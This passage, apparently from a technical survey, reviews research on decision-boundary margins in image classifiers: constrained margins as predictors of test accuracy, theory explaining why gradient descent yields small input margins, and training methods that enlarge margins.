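The average correlation between constrained margin and accuracy is 0.66, so the network with the larger constrained margin is more accurate in 83% of pairs. The average for linearized input margins without the constraint is 0.24. The difference is largest for Oxford Flowers, where the correlation rises from −0.14 to 0.80. Constrained margins also correlate more strongly with accuracy than the first-layer hidden margin does on every task except the two with CINIC-10 images. They require no choice of layer and no normalization, because all networks within a task share an input space.

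Constrained margins have a smaller advantage over other kinds of measures. On the four tasks that decided the competition, they averaged 27, the measure by Schiff and colleagues 24 and the winning entry 23. This lead depends on Task 9, which has only 32 networks. Without it, constrained margins would come last with an average of 19, behind Schiff and colleagues' measure at 21 and the winning entry at 22. Their performance is still notable because they use only distances from unaltered training images, while the other two measure accuracy on altered ones.

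The boundary points found by the two searches also look different. Mouton compared them for ten training images each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The points from the unrestricted search were indistinguishable from the original images. With the constrained search, parts of the photographs turned black or changed colour, and some pieces of clothing gained faint sleeves as the prediction changed to "pullover" or "shirt".

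### Is it the variance that matters?

To check whether any small set of directions would work as well, Mouton measured constrained margins in blocks of ten components, starting with components 1 to 10 and moving to blocks with less and less variance. On both tasks, CIFAR-10 and Oxford Flowers, the first block predicted test accuracy far better than ten components chosen at random. The correlation fell steeply in later blocks and became negative for CIFAR-10. Gradually enlarging the search from the first ten components to the first 50 and beyond also lowered the correlation, until it matched that of ordinary input margins.

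In a similar test, Mouton and colleagues found that the average distance to the boundary dropped quickly after the first few blocks of components. They conclude that the close boundaries behind adversarial vulnerability lie partly along components 100 to 1,000. Beyond component 1,000, the search often failed to find the boundary within the valid pixel range, so the results provide little information about the components with the least variance.

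These tests support the idea that directions of high variance are the useful ones for predicting accuracy. But a thought experiment of Mouton's illustrates that a high-variance direction need not be useful. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a classifier uses only this coordinate. The second coordinate is random noise with standard deviation 10. The first principal component then points along the noise, parallel to the boundary, so the constrained margin is very large. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 instead, the component points across the boundary and the constrained margin is about 1. In both cases the classifier is perfect and its input margin is 1.

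Mouton argues that ordinary image collections don't usually resemble the first case, since constrained margins predict accuracy well on most of them. The argument is reasonable for photographs of centred objects, but it doesn't help us predict whether the method will work on a new dataset.

### Where constrained margins fail

The clearest failure is Task 5. Its networks are almost the same as those of Task 4. Both sets are fully convolutional and were trained on CINIC-10, but only Task 4's used batch normalization. The correlation is 0.67 on Task 4 but 0.23 on Task 5, where the ordinary linearized input margin does better, at 0.36. Task 5 also needs far more components. With the linearized version, its correlation peaks at 0.40 with 270 components, whereas the other development tasks do best with two to five. Mouton found no explanation, and could not check whether batch normalization matters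 elsewhere because there was no record of which other tasks used it.

The relationship between constrained margin and test accuracy can also depend on depth. On Task 1, the relationship is clear among networks with two convolutional layers and among networks with six, but the same margin corresponds to different accuracies in the two groups. Mouton and colleagues saw this pattern to varying degrees on five of the eight tasks, and suggest that shallow networks model the input space differently from deep ones. Constrained margins are therefore most useful for comparing networks of equal depth.

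On Tasks 7 and 8, the correlations are moderate, but all measures perform poorly there, probably because the networks differ so little in accuracy. Even on the difficult tasks, Mouton found no networks that combined a large constrained margin with low accuracy or a small one with high accuracy. A large constrained margin may therefore always help, but this impression comes from plots of trained networks. Mouton did not test whether enlarging the constrained margins improves accuracy.

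### Which components adversarial perturbations use

Mouton also looked at the question from the other side and asked along which components the nearest boundary points lie. The study covered the most accurate, the median and the least accurate network from each of four tasks, with 10,000 images per network. For each image, Mouton did the following:

1. Write the perturbation that reaches the boundary as a combination of all the principal components.
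2. Take the absolute size of each coefficient and divide by the largest, so that every image counts about equally.
3. Add up the results over all images and calculate each component's share of the total.

The components that together account for 70% of the variance in the data received less than about 1% of the total. The middle group, which accounts for the next 29%, had the highest share per component. The last group accounts for only 1% of the variance but has many components, which each received little but together received 40% to 80% of the total.

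The top group contains few components, and 30 components are only 1% of 3,072, so a perturbation spread evenly over all components would also give that group a tiny share. The peak in the middle group is better evidence than the top group's small share. Adding absolute values also inflates the combined share of many small coefficients. If one component has a coefficient of 1 and 100 others have 0.1 each, the 100 small ones make up 91% of the total but only half of the squared length.

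With these reservations, the result agrees with the off-manifold argument that the shortest way to the boundary mostly avoids the directions in which images vary most. Within a task, the shares were also broadly similar for more and less accurate networks, which fits the finding that the nearest boundary is a poor indicator of accuracy.

A direction with low variance can still help to distinguish the classes. In *Hold me tight!*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured distances to the boundary along image patterns of different spatial frequencies. They found that the boundary was far away along directions that did not help to distinguish the classes, and that it moved when they changed which patterns in the training images distinguished them. A close boundary in a low-variance direction may therefore reflect a faint pattern that distinguishes the classes.

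### Distances that grow and distances that shrink

Principal components depend only on the data, but one can also choose directions by how strongly the network responds to them. *Neural Expansion* (2026) does this with the "generalization interval", the distance an example can move in a given direction before the prediction changes. The shortest interval over all directions is the input margin.

The team starts from the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, which contains the derivative of every activation with respect to every pixel. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the input space, each with a singular value σ_i. A short step of length t along v_i moves the activations by about tσ_i. In a trained network, most singular values are close to zero, and for CIFAR-10 networks, typically only 10 to 15 are clearly larger.

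This gives a lower bound on the interval along each direction:

interval along v_i ≥ (m(x) − δ) / (√c · ‖W‖ · σ_i).

Here m(x) is the output margin, c the number of classes, ‖W‖ the largest stretching factor of the last layer, and δ a bound on the error of the linear approximation over the interval. With an output margin of 10, ten classes, ‖W‖ = 2 and no approximation error, the interval is at least 1.6 for a singular value of 1 and at least 158 for a singular value of 0.01. The approximation error would no longer be negligible over that longer distance, so the formula is more reliable for ranking the directions than for estimating the actual distances.

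The team measured the intervals directly in a network with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, using 50 correctly classified images with pixel values from −1 to 1. After one epoch, the intervals were about 7 in nearly all directions. After 50 epochs, the average was 11.5, but the change was uneven. The boundary had moved away along the directions to which the network was least sensitive and closer along those to which it was most sensitive. (The directions come from each network's own Jacobian, so the most sensitive ones after 50 epochs need not be the same as after one.)

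Such uneven change could explain why the average input margin can shrink during training while the test error falls, as in the previous section's Fashion-MNIST experiments. The input margin is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. The boundary can move closer in that direction while moving away in most others, including many that lead to new images of the same class.

Adversarial perturbations also lie much more along the most sensitive directions than natural differences between images do. In the team's measurements, the first five singular directions often held 80% to 95% of the gradient of the loss, which small attacks follow, but typically only 20% to 40% of the difference between two images. That is still a large share in 784 dimensions, where a random change would have less than a tenth of its length along any five directions. Natural differences must lie partly along the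 sensitive directions for the network to distinguish images by them.

### What the correlation with test accuracy shows

To connect these distances with generalization, the team measured intervals from one training image towards another of the same class. An interval above 1 means that the prediction stays the same all the way to the second image. The share of pairs with an interval above 1, one form of what *Neural Expansion* calls "ray coverage", rose from 39% to 82% over ten epochs of training on digits. The average interval rose from 0.76 to 1.24, and test accuracy rose from 86.2% to 91.7%. The correlation between intervals and test accuracy over the epochs was 0.99.

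That figure shows that the two quantities rose together in this network. Anything else that grows steadily during training would also correlate strongly with test accuracy over the same epochs, whether or not it influenced accuracy. The figure also doesn't show that, of two fully trained networks, the one with longer intervals is more accurate, which is what the competition tested. And coverage partly measures accuracy itself, because the prediction can stay the same all the way to the second image only if the network assigns both images to the same class.

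The team therefore tried to change the coverage directly. They added random noise, with 8% of the image's length, to a copy of each training image and applied an extra loss to the noisy copy. In one version, the extra loss rewarded the network for classifying the copy correctly with an output margin of at least 2.5, which should expand the coverage. In another, it rewarded the network for confidently misclassifying the copy, which should restrict the coverage. The table shows averages over three runs.

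| Network | Extra loss | Test accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | None | 87.4 | 78.3 | 1.87 |
| | Expand | 89.0 | 81.2 | 1.94 |
| | Restrict | 75.2 | 60.7 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | None | 85.3 | 73.8 | 2.01 |
| | Expand | 86.4 | 74.3 | 2.04 |
| | Restrict | 77.9 | 54.3 | 1.49 |

Accuracy and coverage moved in the same direction each time, which is stronger evidence than a correlation over epochs. But the large drops come from training a network to give wrong answers close to its training images. The digit network's training accuracy fell to 73.9%, about as low as its test accuracy, so the network failed to fit the training data and the gap between training and test accuracy did not widen. The small gains from expansion are a fairer test. For Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points while coverage rose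 by only 0.5, less than its variation between runs. Training on noisy copies could also have improved accuracy in some other way.

Wrong predictions can also have high coverage. In tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, lines from training images of the predicted class often reached a test image without the prediction changing, even when it was wrong. Coverage describes how the network extends each class from training images to new ones, whether or not the class is correct.

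### How much boundary lies near the data

One can also measure how much of the decision boundary lies in a given region, rather than how far away it is. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko start from the idea that a simple boundary has a smaller surface area than a convoluted one and should generalize better. They draw 100,000 random points from a region and count the share that an attack can push across the boundary with a tiny perturbation, between 0.0003 and 0.003 in the maximum norm. The points that can be pushed across form a thin layer around the boundary, and the volume of a thin enough layer is proportional to the boundary's surface area.

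The result depends on where one looks, and they chose three regions:

- **All possible inputs:** every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Most of these look like random noise and have nothing to do with the task.
- **Around the training images:** all images that differ from a training image by at most 0.2 in any pixel, or 0.05 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.
- **Between the classes:** the same kind of neighbourhood around boundary points. They find these points by repeatedly halving the line between two training images of different classes.

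They trained networks on digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5 in the last hidden layer, ten networks for each rate. They left out the results for the first region because the measurements were too noisy. In the convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The amount of boundary between the classes generally rose with dropout, even where accuracy was still improving.

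The fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. For digits, the amount of boundary around the training images was again lowest near the best dropout rate. For Fashion-MNIST, it fell steadily as dropout increased, and the best accuracy coincided with a maximum in the amount of boundary between the classes. The claim in the paper's abstract that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy for convolutional networks is too strong, since it fits at most one of the two regions, and only roughly. Most of the convolutional networks with more dropout also trained for more epochs, so the differences between networks may not be due to dropout alone.

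Even in the region around the training images, most images would never occur. A random point in this region differs from its training image by independent noise in every pixel. For digits, the Euclidean distance between the two is typically about 3.2. The nearest boundary of an ordinary digit network is closer than that, and in the earlier measurements it lay within 2 of almost all test images. The method therefore limits the search for the boundary to this region but, unlike constrained margins, not to directions in which the data vary.

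## Why ordinary training can produce small input margins

For photographs and digits, adversarial training has produced networks with the same architecture as standard ones but much larger input margins, so the data do not always force the decision boundary to lie close to the examples. Standard training does not find these networks. This may be partly because gradient descent enlarges the margin relative to the size of the weights, rather than the margin in the input space. For two-layer networks, several proofs link this weight-relative margin to small input margins.

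### The margin that gradient descent enlarges

Cross-entropy loss stays above zero even when a network classifies every training example correctly, and training can lower it further by raising the output margins. Multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than one raises these margins without moving the decision boundary. To correct for this scaling, one divides the output margin by a power of the weights' norm.

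Let θ be the list of all the weights and p the number of layers. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by α multiplies every logit by αᵖ. Networks with this property are called homogeneous. For them,

parameter-space margin = smallest output margin on the training set / ‖θ‖ᵖ.

Doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by eight, so the parameter-space margin stays the same.

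Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that training tends to increase this quantity under the following conditions:

- The network is homogeneous. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks qualify if they have no biases, and a two-layer network may have biases in its hidden layer.
- The loss shrinks exponentially as the output margin grows, which is true of the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses.
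- At some point the training loss falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is on the correct side of the boundary.
- Training follows gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For steps of ordinary size, the proof requires activation functions smoother than the ReLU.

From that point on, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and a smoothed version of the parameter-space margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, the smoothed version replaces the smallest output margin with −ln(e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …), where m₁, m₂, … are the output margins of the training examples. With 50,000 examples, this differs from the smallest margin by at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Divided by ‖θ‖ᵖ, this difference tends to zero as the weights grow.

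The shape of the loss explains why the smallest margins rise. An example with an output margin of 5 contributes e^(−5) to the exponential loss, 148 times as much as an example with a margin of 10, so the gradient depends mostly on the examples with the smallest margins. Lyu and Li's proof splits each movement of the weights θ into a part that lengthens θ and a part that turns it. Lengthening alone leaves the parameter-space margin unchanged, and they show that any turning raises a smoothed version of that margin.

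The direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to an output margin of at least 1 on every training example.

This is the support vector machine's optimization problem, with all the network's weights in place of a single plane's. Solving it would maximize the parameter-space margin, but gradient flow is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution (the KKT conditions). Other weights, even nearby ones, may give a larger parameter-space margin.

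### Distance in a linear classifier, but not in a deep one

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, p is 1 and the parameter-space margin is the smallest output margin divided by ‖w‖, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest training example. Every stationary point also maximizes this margin, so gradient descent converges towards the support vector machine. However, the guarantee concerns Euclidean distance. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how the plane with the largest Euclidean distance can do badly under perturbations measured in the maximum norm.

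For a fully connected ReLU network with two classes, ‖θ‖ᵖ is at least as large as the product of the layers' stretching factors, so the parameter-space margin is a lower limit on the input margin of every training example. Lyu and Li therefore suggested that longer training might make networks more robust, and they saw noticeable improvements on both training and test images. But in a deep network, ‖θ‖ᵖ does not measure how steep the function is near an example, so raising this lower limit need not raise the input margin.

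An example with clustered data shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters in a 10,000-dimensional space, with 50 clusters in class A and 50 in class B. The cluster centres are mutually orthogonal vectors of length 100. We can choose the axes so that each centre lies on its own axis, with class A on axes 1 to 50 and class B on axes 51 to 100. The first centre then has coordinate 100 on axis 1 and zero on every other axis.

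A simple network for this task has two hidden neurons. One adds up coordinates 1 to 50, the other adds up coordinates 51 to 100, and the network subtracts the second sum from the first. At the first centre, the output is 100 − 0 = 100. Now lower each of the first 50 coordinates by 1 and raise each of the next 50 by 1:

- The sum for class A is 99 − 49 = 50.
- The sum for class B is 50.

The move ties the two classes, and its length is only √100 = 10. No shorter move reaches the boundary, because the difference between the sums changes by at most 10 per unit of distance.

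The new point is still far closer to the first centre than to any other, because its coordinate is 99 on that centre's axis and at most 1 on the others. An input starting at the first centre would have to move halfway to a centre of class B before a nearest-centre classifier changed its answer. Two centres are 100√2, or about 141, apart, so halfway is a move of about 71.

A ReLU network can come close to this distance by using a separate neuron for each centre. Neuron j computes max(x_j/50 − 1, 0), which is 1 at its own centre and 0 at the others. The network adds the outputs of the class A neurons and subtracts those of the class B neurons. A move shorter than 50 from the first centre cannot switch that centre's neuron off or any other neuron on, so the predicted class cannot change.

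To compare parameter-space margins, we scale the summing network so that its output is also 1 at every centre of class A and −1 at every centre of class B. In both networks, we divide the scale between the layers to minimize the norm. The squared weights and biases then sum to about 0.28 in the summing network and about 200 in the threshold network.

| Network | Parameter-space margin | Distance from a centre to the boundary |
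|---|---|---|
| Summing | 1/0.28, or 3.5 | 10 |
| Threshold | 1/200, or 0.005 | at least 50 |

The summing network's parameter-space margin is about 700 times the other network's, but its input margin is at most a fifth as large. The biases account for most of the required parameter size. A small weight produces a large response when it multiplies a coordinate of 100, but no input coordinate multiplies a bias, so the threshold of −1 needs large parameters.

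### What two-layer networks converge to

This comparison of hand-built networks doesn't show which one training would find. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, answer that question for two-layer ReLU networks. They assume m training examples of length √d in d dimensions, with every pair close to a right angle. If q is the largest inner product between two examples, in absolute value, the number of examples must satisfy

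m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(q + 1)).

The theorem covers up to 3,333 exactly orthogonal examples in 10,000 dimensions. For random examples, q grows roughly like √d, so the theorem covers only about √d of them, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Vardi and colleagues first show that a network with one thresholded neuron per example, as above, can keep the boundary at least a fixed fraction of √d away from every training example. They then prove that every stationary point is much less robust. If the smaller class makes up a share c of the examples, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/(c²m)) changes the network's answer for every training example. With 100 examples at the 100 centres above, the formula gives √(10,000 / (0.25 × 100)) = 20, up to a constant factor.

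The perturbation always lies along the same line. Its direction z is the sum of the examples of class A minus the sum of the examples of class B. Subtracting a multiple of z from any example of class A, or adding it to any example of class B, changes the answer. The proof has four steps:

1. At a stationary point, each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training examples that activate it. Examples of the class the neuron favours have positive coefficients, and the others have negative ones. Only examples with an output margin of exactly 1 can have a coefficient other than zero.
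2. All the training examples have an output margin of exactly 1. If one had a larger margin, its coefficients would be zero, and its output could come only from its small overlaps with other examples. Some other example would then need such large coefficients that its own output margin would exceed 1, but in that case its coefficients would have to be zero.
3. Take an example of class A and move it against z. Because of how the weights are built, no neuron that favours A responds more strongly than before.
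4. The same move raises the input of every neuron that favours B. Some of these neurons may be off at first, but stationarity keeps them close to their thresholds. A short part of the move brings them all to the threshold, and the rest raises their combined response by at least 2. The output falls from 1 to −1 or below.

The last step does not apply to the threshold network because its biases keep the other neurons far below their thresholds. A stationary point cannot have such strongly negative biases under these assumptions.

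The proof does not depend on the network's width or on how training started. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with more examples than the proof covers. They used inputs of dimension d from 100 to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 when d is 1,000), and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. In every case, at least 92% of the examples had an output margin within 10% of the smallest one, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's answer on all of these. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

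However, the labels in these experiments were random, so there was nothing to generalize. The theorem, too, concerns only the training examples.

### Good generalization and small margins from the same cause

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to new examples. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. Each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ of at most 1 per coordinate, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, which is enough for every cluster to appear in it. For 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, this is about 8,500 examples.

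They prove that with high probability all of the following hold together:

- Every stationary point classifies nearly all new examples correctly, however wide the network is.
- A perturbation with a length of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters, changes the answer for nearly all new examples.
- There is another two-layer network that is just as suitable for the task, and for nearly all new examples its boundary is more than √d/8 away.

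The same property makes the network both accurate and vulnerable to small perturbations. Taken together, the neurons that favour class A have large components of similar size along every cluster centre of class A. A new example overlaps strongly with its own cluster's centre and only weakly with the others, so the network classifies it correctly. But a perturbation can change the example slightly along all k centres at once, and these small changes add up in the output.

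The summing network shows both effects. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates has a length of about 100, the same as the centre. This noise changes the difference between the two sums by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 10. The lead is 100, so the noise almost never changes the answer, whereas a move of length 10 in a chosen direction does.

High accuracy does not require this vulnerability. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. When the noise is small, both classify new examples correctly almost always, but changing the nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction takes a perturbation of order √d. The small margins therefore come from the kind of network that training selects, at least in these data.

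The result also fits two known properties of adversarial perturbations. One perturbation can often fool a network on many images, and perturbations computed for one network often fool other networks. In this result, the perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and labels, so the same one works for almost all examples and for every network that gradient flow might reach.

The assumptions are strict. With q now the largest inner product between two centres, the number of clusters has to satisfy

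k(q + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1) / 10.

For 100 orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions, this holds only if σ is below about 0.0024, so the noise has length at most about 0.24. The condition also implies that a linear classifier could separate almost all of the data. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including data that no linear classifier can separate.

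### Averaged features

Training reaches stationary points only in the limit of infinite time, but *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses ordinary gradient descent with a finite number of steps. It assumes exactly orthogonal centres, small random initial weights and fixed output weights. Under these conditions, the incoming weights of every neuron end up pointing in almost the same direction as the average of the centres in the class that neuron favours. Up to scale, the trained network computes nearly the same function as the summing network above. This confirms, in a slightly different setting, Min and Vidal's conjecture in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024).

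The proof requires at least on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions and k⁷ examples, where k is the number of clusters. For 100 clusters, that means 10²⁰ dimensions, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues also observed the phenomenon under much milder conditions, in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

Their remedy is to train with more detailed labels. If the network must predict each example's cluster and not only its class, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d.

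Detailed labels do not guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues construct a network whose score for each cluster depends on that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It classifies the clusters correctly with almost no loss, but in the example with 100 clusters, moving an input by about 19 would change the network's prediction. Training on detailed labels improves robustness because gradient descent happens to find a more robust solution.

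To test the idea on images, they divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 to predict only the group and another to predict which of the ten classes an image belonged to, then tested both on telling the groups apart. The network trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy. Training with ten labels also gave higher robust accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones.

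This agrees with the theory, but it doesn't establish that averaging is the main reason for small margins in photographs. The ResNet-50 described earlier learned all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the boundary was still within 0.25 of nearly every test image. The network may combine many distinct features within each class, but this experiment did not separate them. Li and colleagues also looked for averaging in the weights, but for CIFAR-10 they retrained only the last two layers of a network that had already learned the image features.

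Min and Vidal change the activation function instead of the labels. Their polynomial ReLU raises a neuron's positive response to a power, and neurons then tend to learn single cluster centres. A comparison of two neurons with incoming weights of length 1 suggests why:

- A neuron that points at one centre of class A responds to that centre with 100 and to the other 49 with zero, for a total of 100.
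- A neuron that points at the average of all 50 centres responds to each with about 14, for a total of about 707.

With an ordinary ReLU, the averaging neuron has the larger total response. If the activation function cubes the responses, the single-centre neuron has the larger total, 1,000,000 compared with about 141,000. The calculation leaves out most of what happens during training, but it shows how a small change to the network can favour separate features.

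Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 paper by Min and Vidal on data drawn from Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres (length 1 and at right angles). It proves that gradient flow with polynomial ReLUs finds networks that withstand perturbations of a constant size. These centres are always √2 apart, so that size is a fixed fraction of the distance between them, however many clusters there are.

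### A slow approach to the best boundary

The positive result describes gradient flow and leaves open how many steps gradient descent would need. Smorodinsky and colleagues study this question in about the smallest possible case, with one training example at x = −1, another at x = 1, and a network with two neurons:

f(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0).

The best boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. Gradient descent provably converges to it from almost every starting point with low enough loss. But after t steps, the boundary's distance to the nearer example falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to 1/ln t.

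The slowness comes from the way the two neurons divide the work. Eventually each is active for only one of the examples, and from then on its weight and bias always change by equal amounts. The boundary is at

x\* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and biases, while the denominator grows only like ln t. If the numerator is 1, the boundary is within 0.1 of the middle once the denominator reaches 10, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps with a typical step size. Coming within 0.01 requires a denominator of 100, which takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, steps.

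Biases usually start at zero, so the boundary starts exactly in the middle. Unless the two weights are balanced, training then pushes the boundary away from the middle before it slowly returns. In 10,000 simulated runs from random starting weights, 2,368 reached a low loss, and theory predicts a final numerator above 1 in about 10% of such runs.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is true for reaching the exact optimum, but a boundary 0.1 from the middle still has 90% of the best possible distance. Slow convergence in this example therefore cannot explain a boundary ten times closer to the data than it could be. In the cluster data, longer training would not solve the problem because training converges to a network with small margins.

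### How far the two-layer theory reaches

Lyu and Li's theorem applies to homogeneous networks of any depth, but the proofs that stationary points have small input margins cover only two layers. Vardi and colleagues list deeper networks as an open question. Most practical networks also have biases in several layers, which breaks homogeneity. Lyu and Li found that the parameter-space margin also kept rising during training in a convolutional network with biases, but they had no proof for that case.

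It is also unclear what the clusters would be in a set of photographs. In the example with orthogonal centres, the summing network's boundary is closer than the halfway point by a factor of √(k/2), which is about 7 for 100 clusters. For the standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the earlier rough estimates give a factor of 11 to 28, which would correspond to 250 to 1,600 clusters. Those counts are plausible for 50,000 photographs, but they are not evidence for the theory, because nobody has identified the clusters or shown that their centres are nearly orthogonal.

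Theunissen and colleagues found larger margins in wider networks, whereas width had almost no effect in the experiments of Vardi and colleagues. The theorems set an upper limit on the distance, up to a constant factor, at every width. Margins can still vary below that limit, especially in networks whose training stops long before they approach a stationary point.

The theorems about stationary points describe only where training leads, so they don't determine whether input margins grow or shrink during training. Mickisch and colleagues saw them shrink in a network trained on images of clothing, while Lyu and Li saw robustness improve with longer training. Feature averaging could shrink margins even as test accuracy rises. As a network learns to respond to more features, it can classify more new images correctly, but an adversarial perturbation can also combine small changes in more directions.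 It is not yet known whether this explains the decline that Mickisch and colleagues measured.

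## Training networks to have larger margins

Comparing trained networks can show that larger margins accompany better generalization, but not that they cause it. Training the same architecture with and without a method that enlarges margins is a better test of cause, though most of these methods also change other properties of the network. Different methods enlarge different margins, and a method can affect clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test images) and robust accuracy differently.

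### A hinge loss on linearized margins

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues carried the idea behind the support vector machine over to deep networks. Their loss demands that every training example lie at least a distance γ from the boundary, on the correct side. The penalty depends on the example's distance d to the boundary:

- A correctly classified example costs γ − d if d is less than γ, and nothing otherwise.
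- A misclassified example costs γ + d, because it is d away from the boundary and should be γ beyond it.

With γ = 1, a correctly classified example at a distance of 0.3 from the decision boundary has a loss of 0.7, and a misclassified one at the same distance has a loss of 1.3.

The true distance is too expensive to compute, so the loss uses the linearized margin. For the true class y and another class j, the penalty at a given layer is

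max(0, γ + (f_j − f_y) / (‖∇f_j − ∇f_y‖\* + ε)),

where the gradients are with respect to that layer's activations and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The full loss adds up these penalties over the training examples and over several layers, which can include the input, and also contains a small share of cross-entropy.

Computing the exact gradient of this loss would require differentiating the gradients in the denominator a second time, which takes much more memory. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant when they update the weights and recompute it in the next forward pass. With this shortcut, training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

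The shortcut can favor an update that raises the computed distance without moving the boundary. In the linear example from the start, the output margin is 20, the slope is 5 and the distance is 4. Multiplying the weights and the offset by 1.1 raises the output margin to 22. With the slope held at 5, the computed distance rises to 4.4, but the true distance is still 4. The loss also has no normalization at hidden layers, so rescaling the layers can lower it.

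With all the correctly labelled training data, the margin loss had no advantage in clean accuracy. It reached 99.4% on handwritten digits, about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet, the same as cross-entropy. The gains came when the data were poor:

- **Wrong labels:** after random changes to 80% of the digit labels, the Euclidean version had a test accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean and maximum-norm versions gained 4 to 10 percentage points.
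- **Little data:** with only 68 digits to learn from, the maximum-norm version gained about 3.7 points. With 1% or 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, the version that measures distance by the sum of absolute changes gained 2.5.

The best norm varied from test to test, and the maximum-norm version did slightly worse than cross-entropy on digits with wrong labels. Enlarging margins at all layers worked better than enlarging them only at the input, even against adversarial perturbations, which change only the input.

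The evidence for robustness is weaker. On ImageNet, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 33% to 44% when the attack changed each pixel value by 0.1. Elsayed and colleagues tested only this attack and its repeated version, and such attacks can miss boundary points close to an image. They can also fail because the logits are very large, as in the network that looked robust until Croce and Hein scaled its logits down. Ding and colleagues judged that methods based on first-order estimates of the margin had not achieved strong robustness.

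### Differentiating through an attack

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, replace the one-step estimate with the length of a DeepFool perturbation. The perturbation is a function of the weights, so one can calculate how changing them would affect its length. They add a term to the cross-entropy loss that rewards longer perturbations for correctly classified examples and shorter ones for misclassified examples.

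Yan and colleagues differentiate through the gradients that DeepFool uses. On digits, a network with two hidden layers had a test error of 0.90% with this method, 1.46% when they treated the gradients as constants, and 1.79% with cross-entropy alone. Elsayed and colleagues had also tried both ways of handling the gradients on digits and found hardly any difference in accuracy. They used a convolutional network and a one-step margin, so treating the gradients as constants may do less harm in their method.

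The table gives test error and average margin on test images for the ordinary network and then for the network trained with the added term.

| Data and network | Test error (%) | Average input margin |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers | 1.79 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 1.90 |
| SVHN, ResNet-56 | 1.72 / 1.63 | 0.54 / 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 5.96 / 5.75 | 0.16 / 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 5.75 / 5.61 | 0.11 / 0.18 |
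| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 26.70 / 26.54 | 0.06 / 0.14 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.85 / 23.54 | 0.82 / 1.74 |

The margins roughly doubled in most cases, but the effect on accuracy varied widely. The method removed half of the errors on digits and 21 of the 596 errors with the ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. If input margins were the main cause of good generalization, one would expect doubling them to have a larger effect.

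The measured margins may be too large, because DeepFool gives only an upper bound and the networks were trained against DeepFool. In the ImageNet comparison, Yan and colleagues continued training an already trained network with the added term, so part of the small gain could come from the extra training. They report that each pass through the data usually takes 6 to 14 times as long as with cross-entropy.

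### Making the network less steep

The distance to the boundary is the output margin divided by the average steepness on the way there, so making the network less steep can also increase this distance. Sokolić and colleagues penalize a simplified version of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries).

A network can lower the penalty just by shrinking all its logits, which doesn't move the decision boundary away from the examples. But shrinking the logits also reduces the output margin, which raises the cross-entropy loss. Minimizing both terms together therefore favours a boundary farther from the examples. The method helped most when training data were very scarce, but it limits steepness only at the training examples, so the network can still be steep a short distance away.

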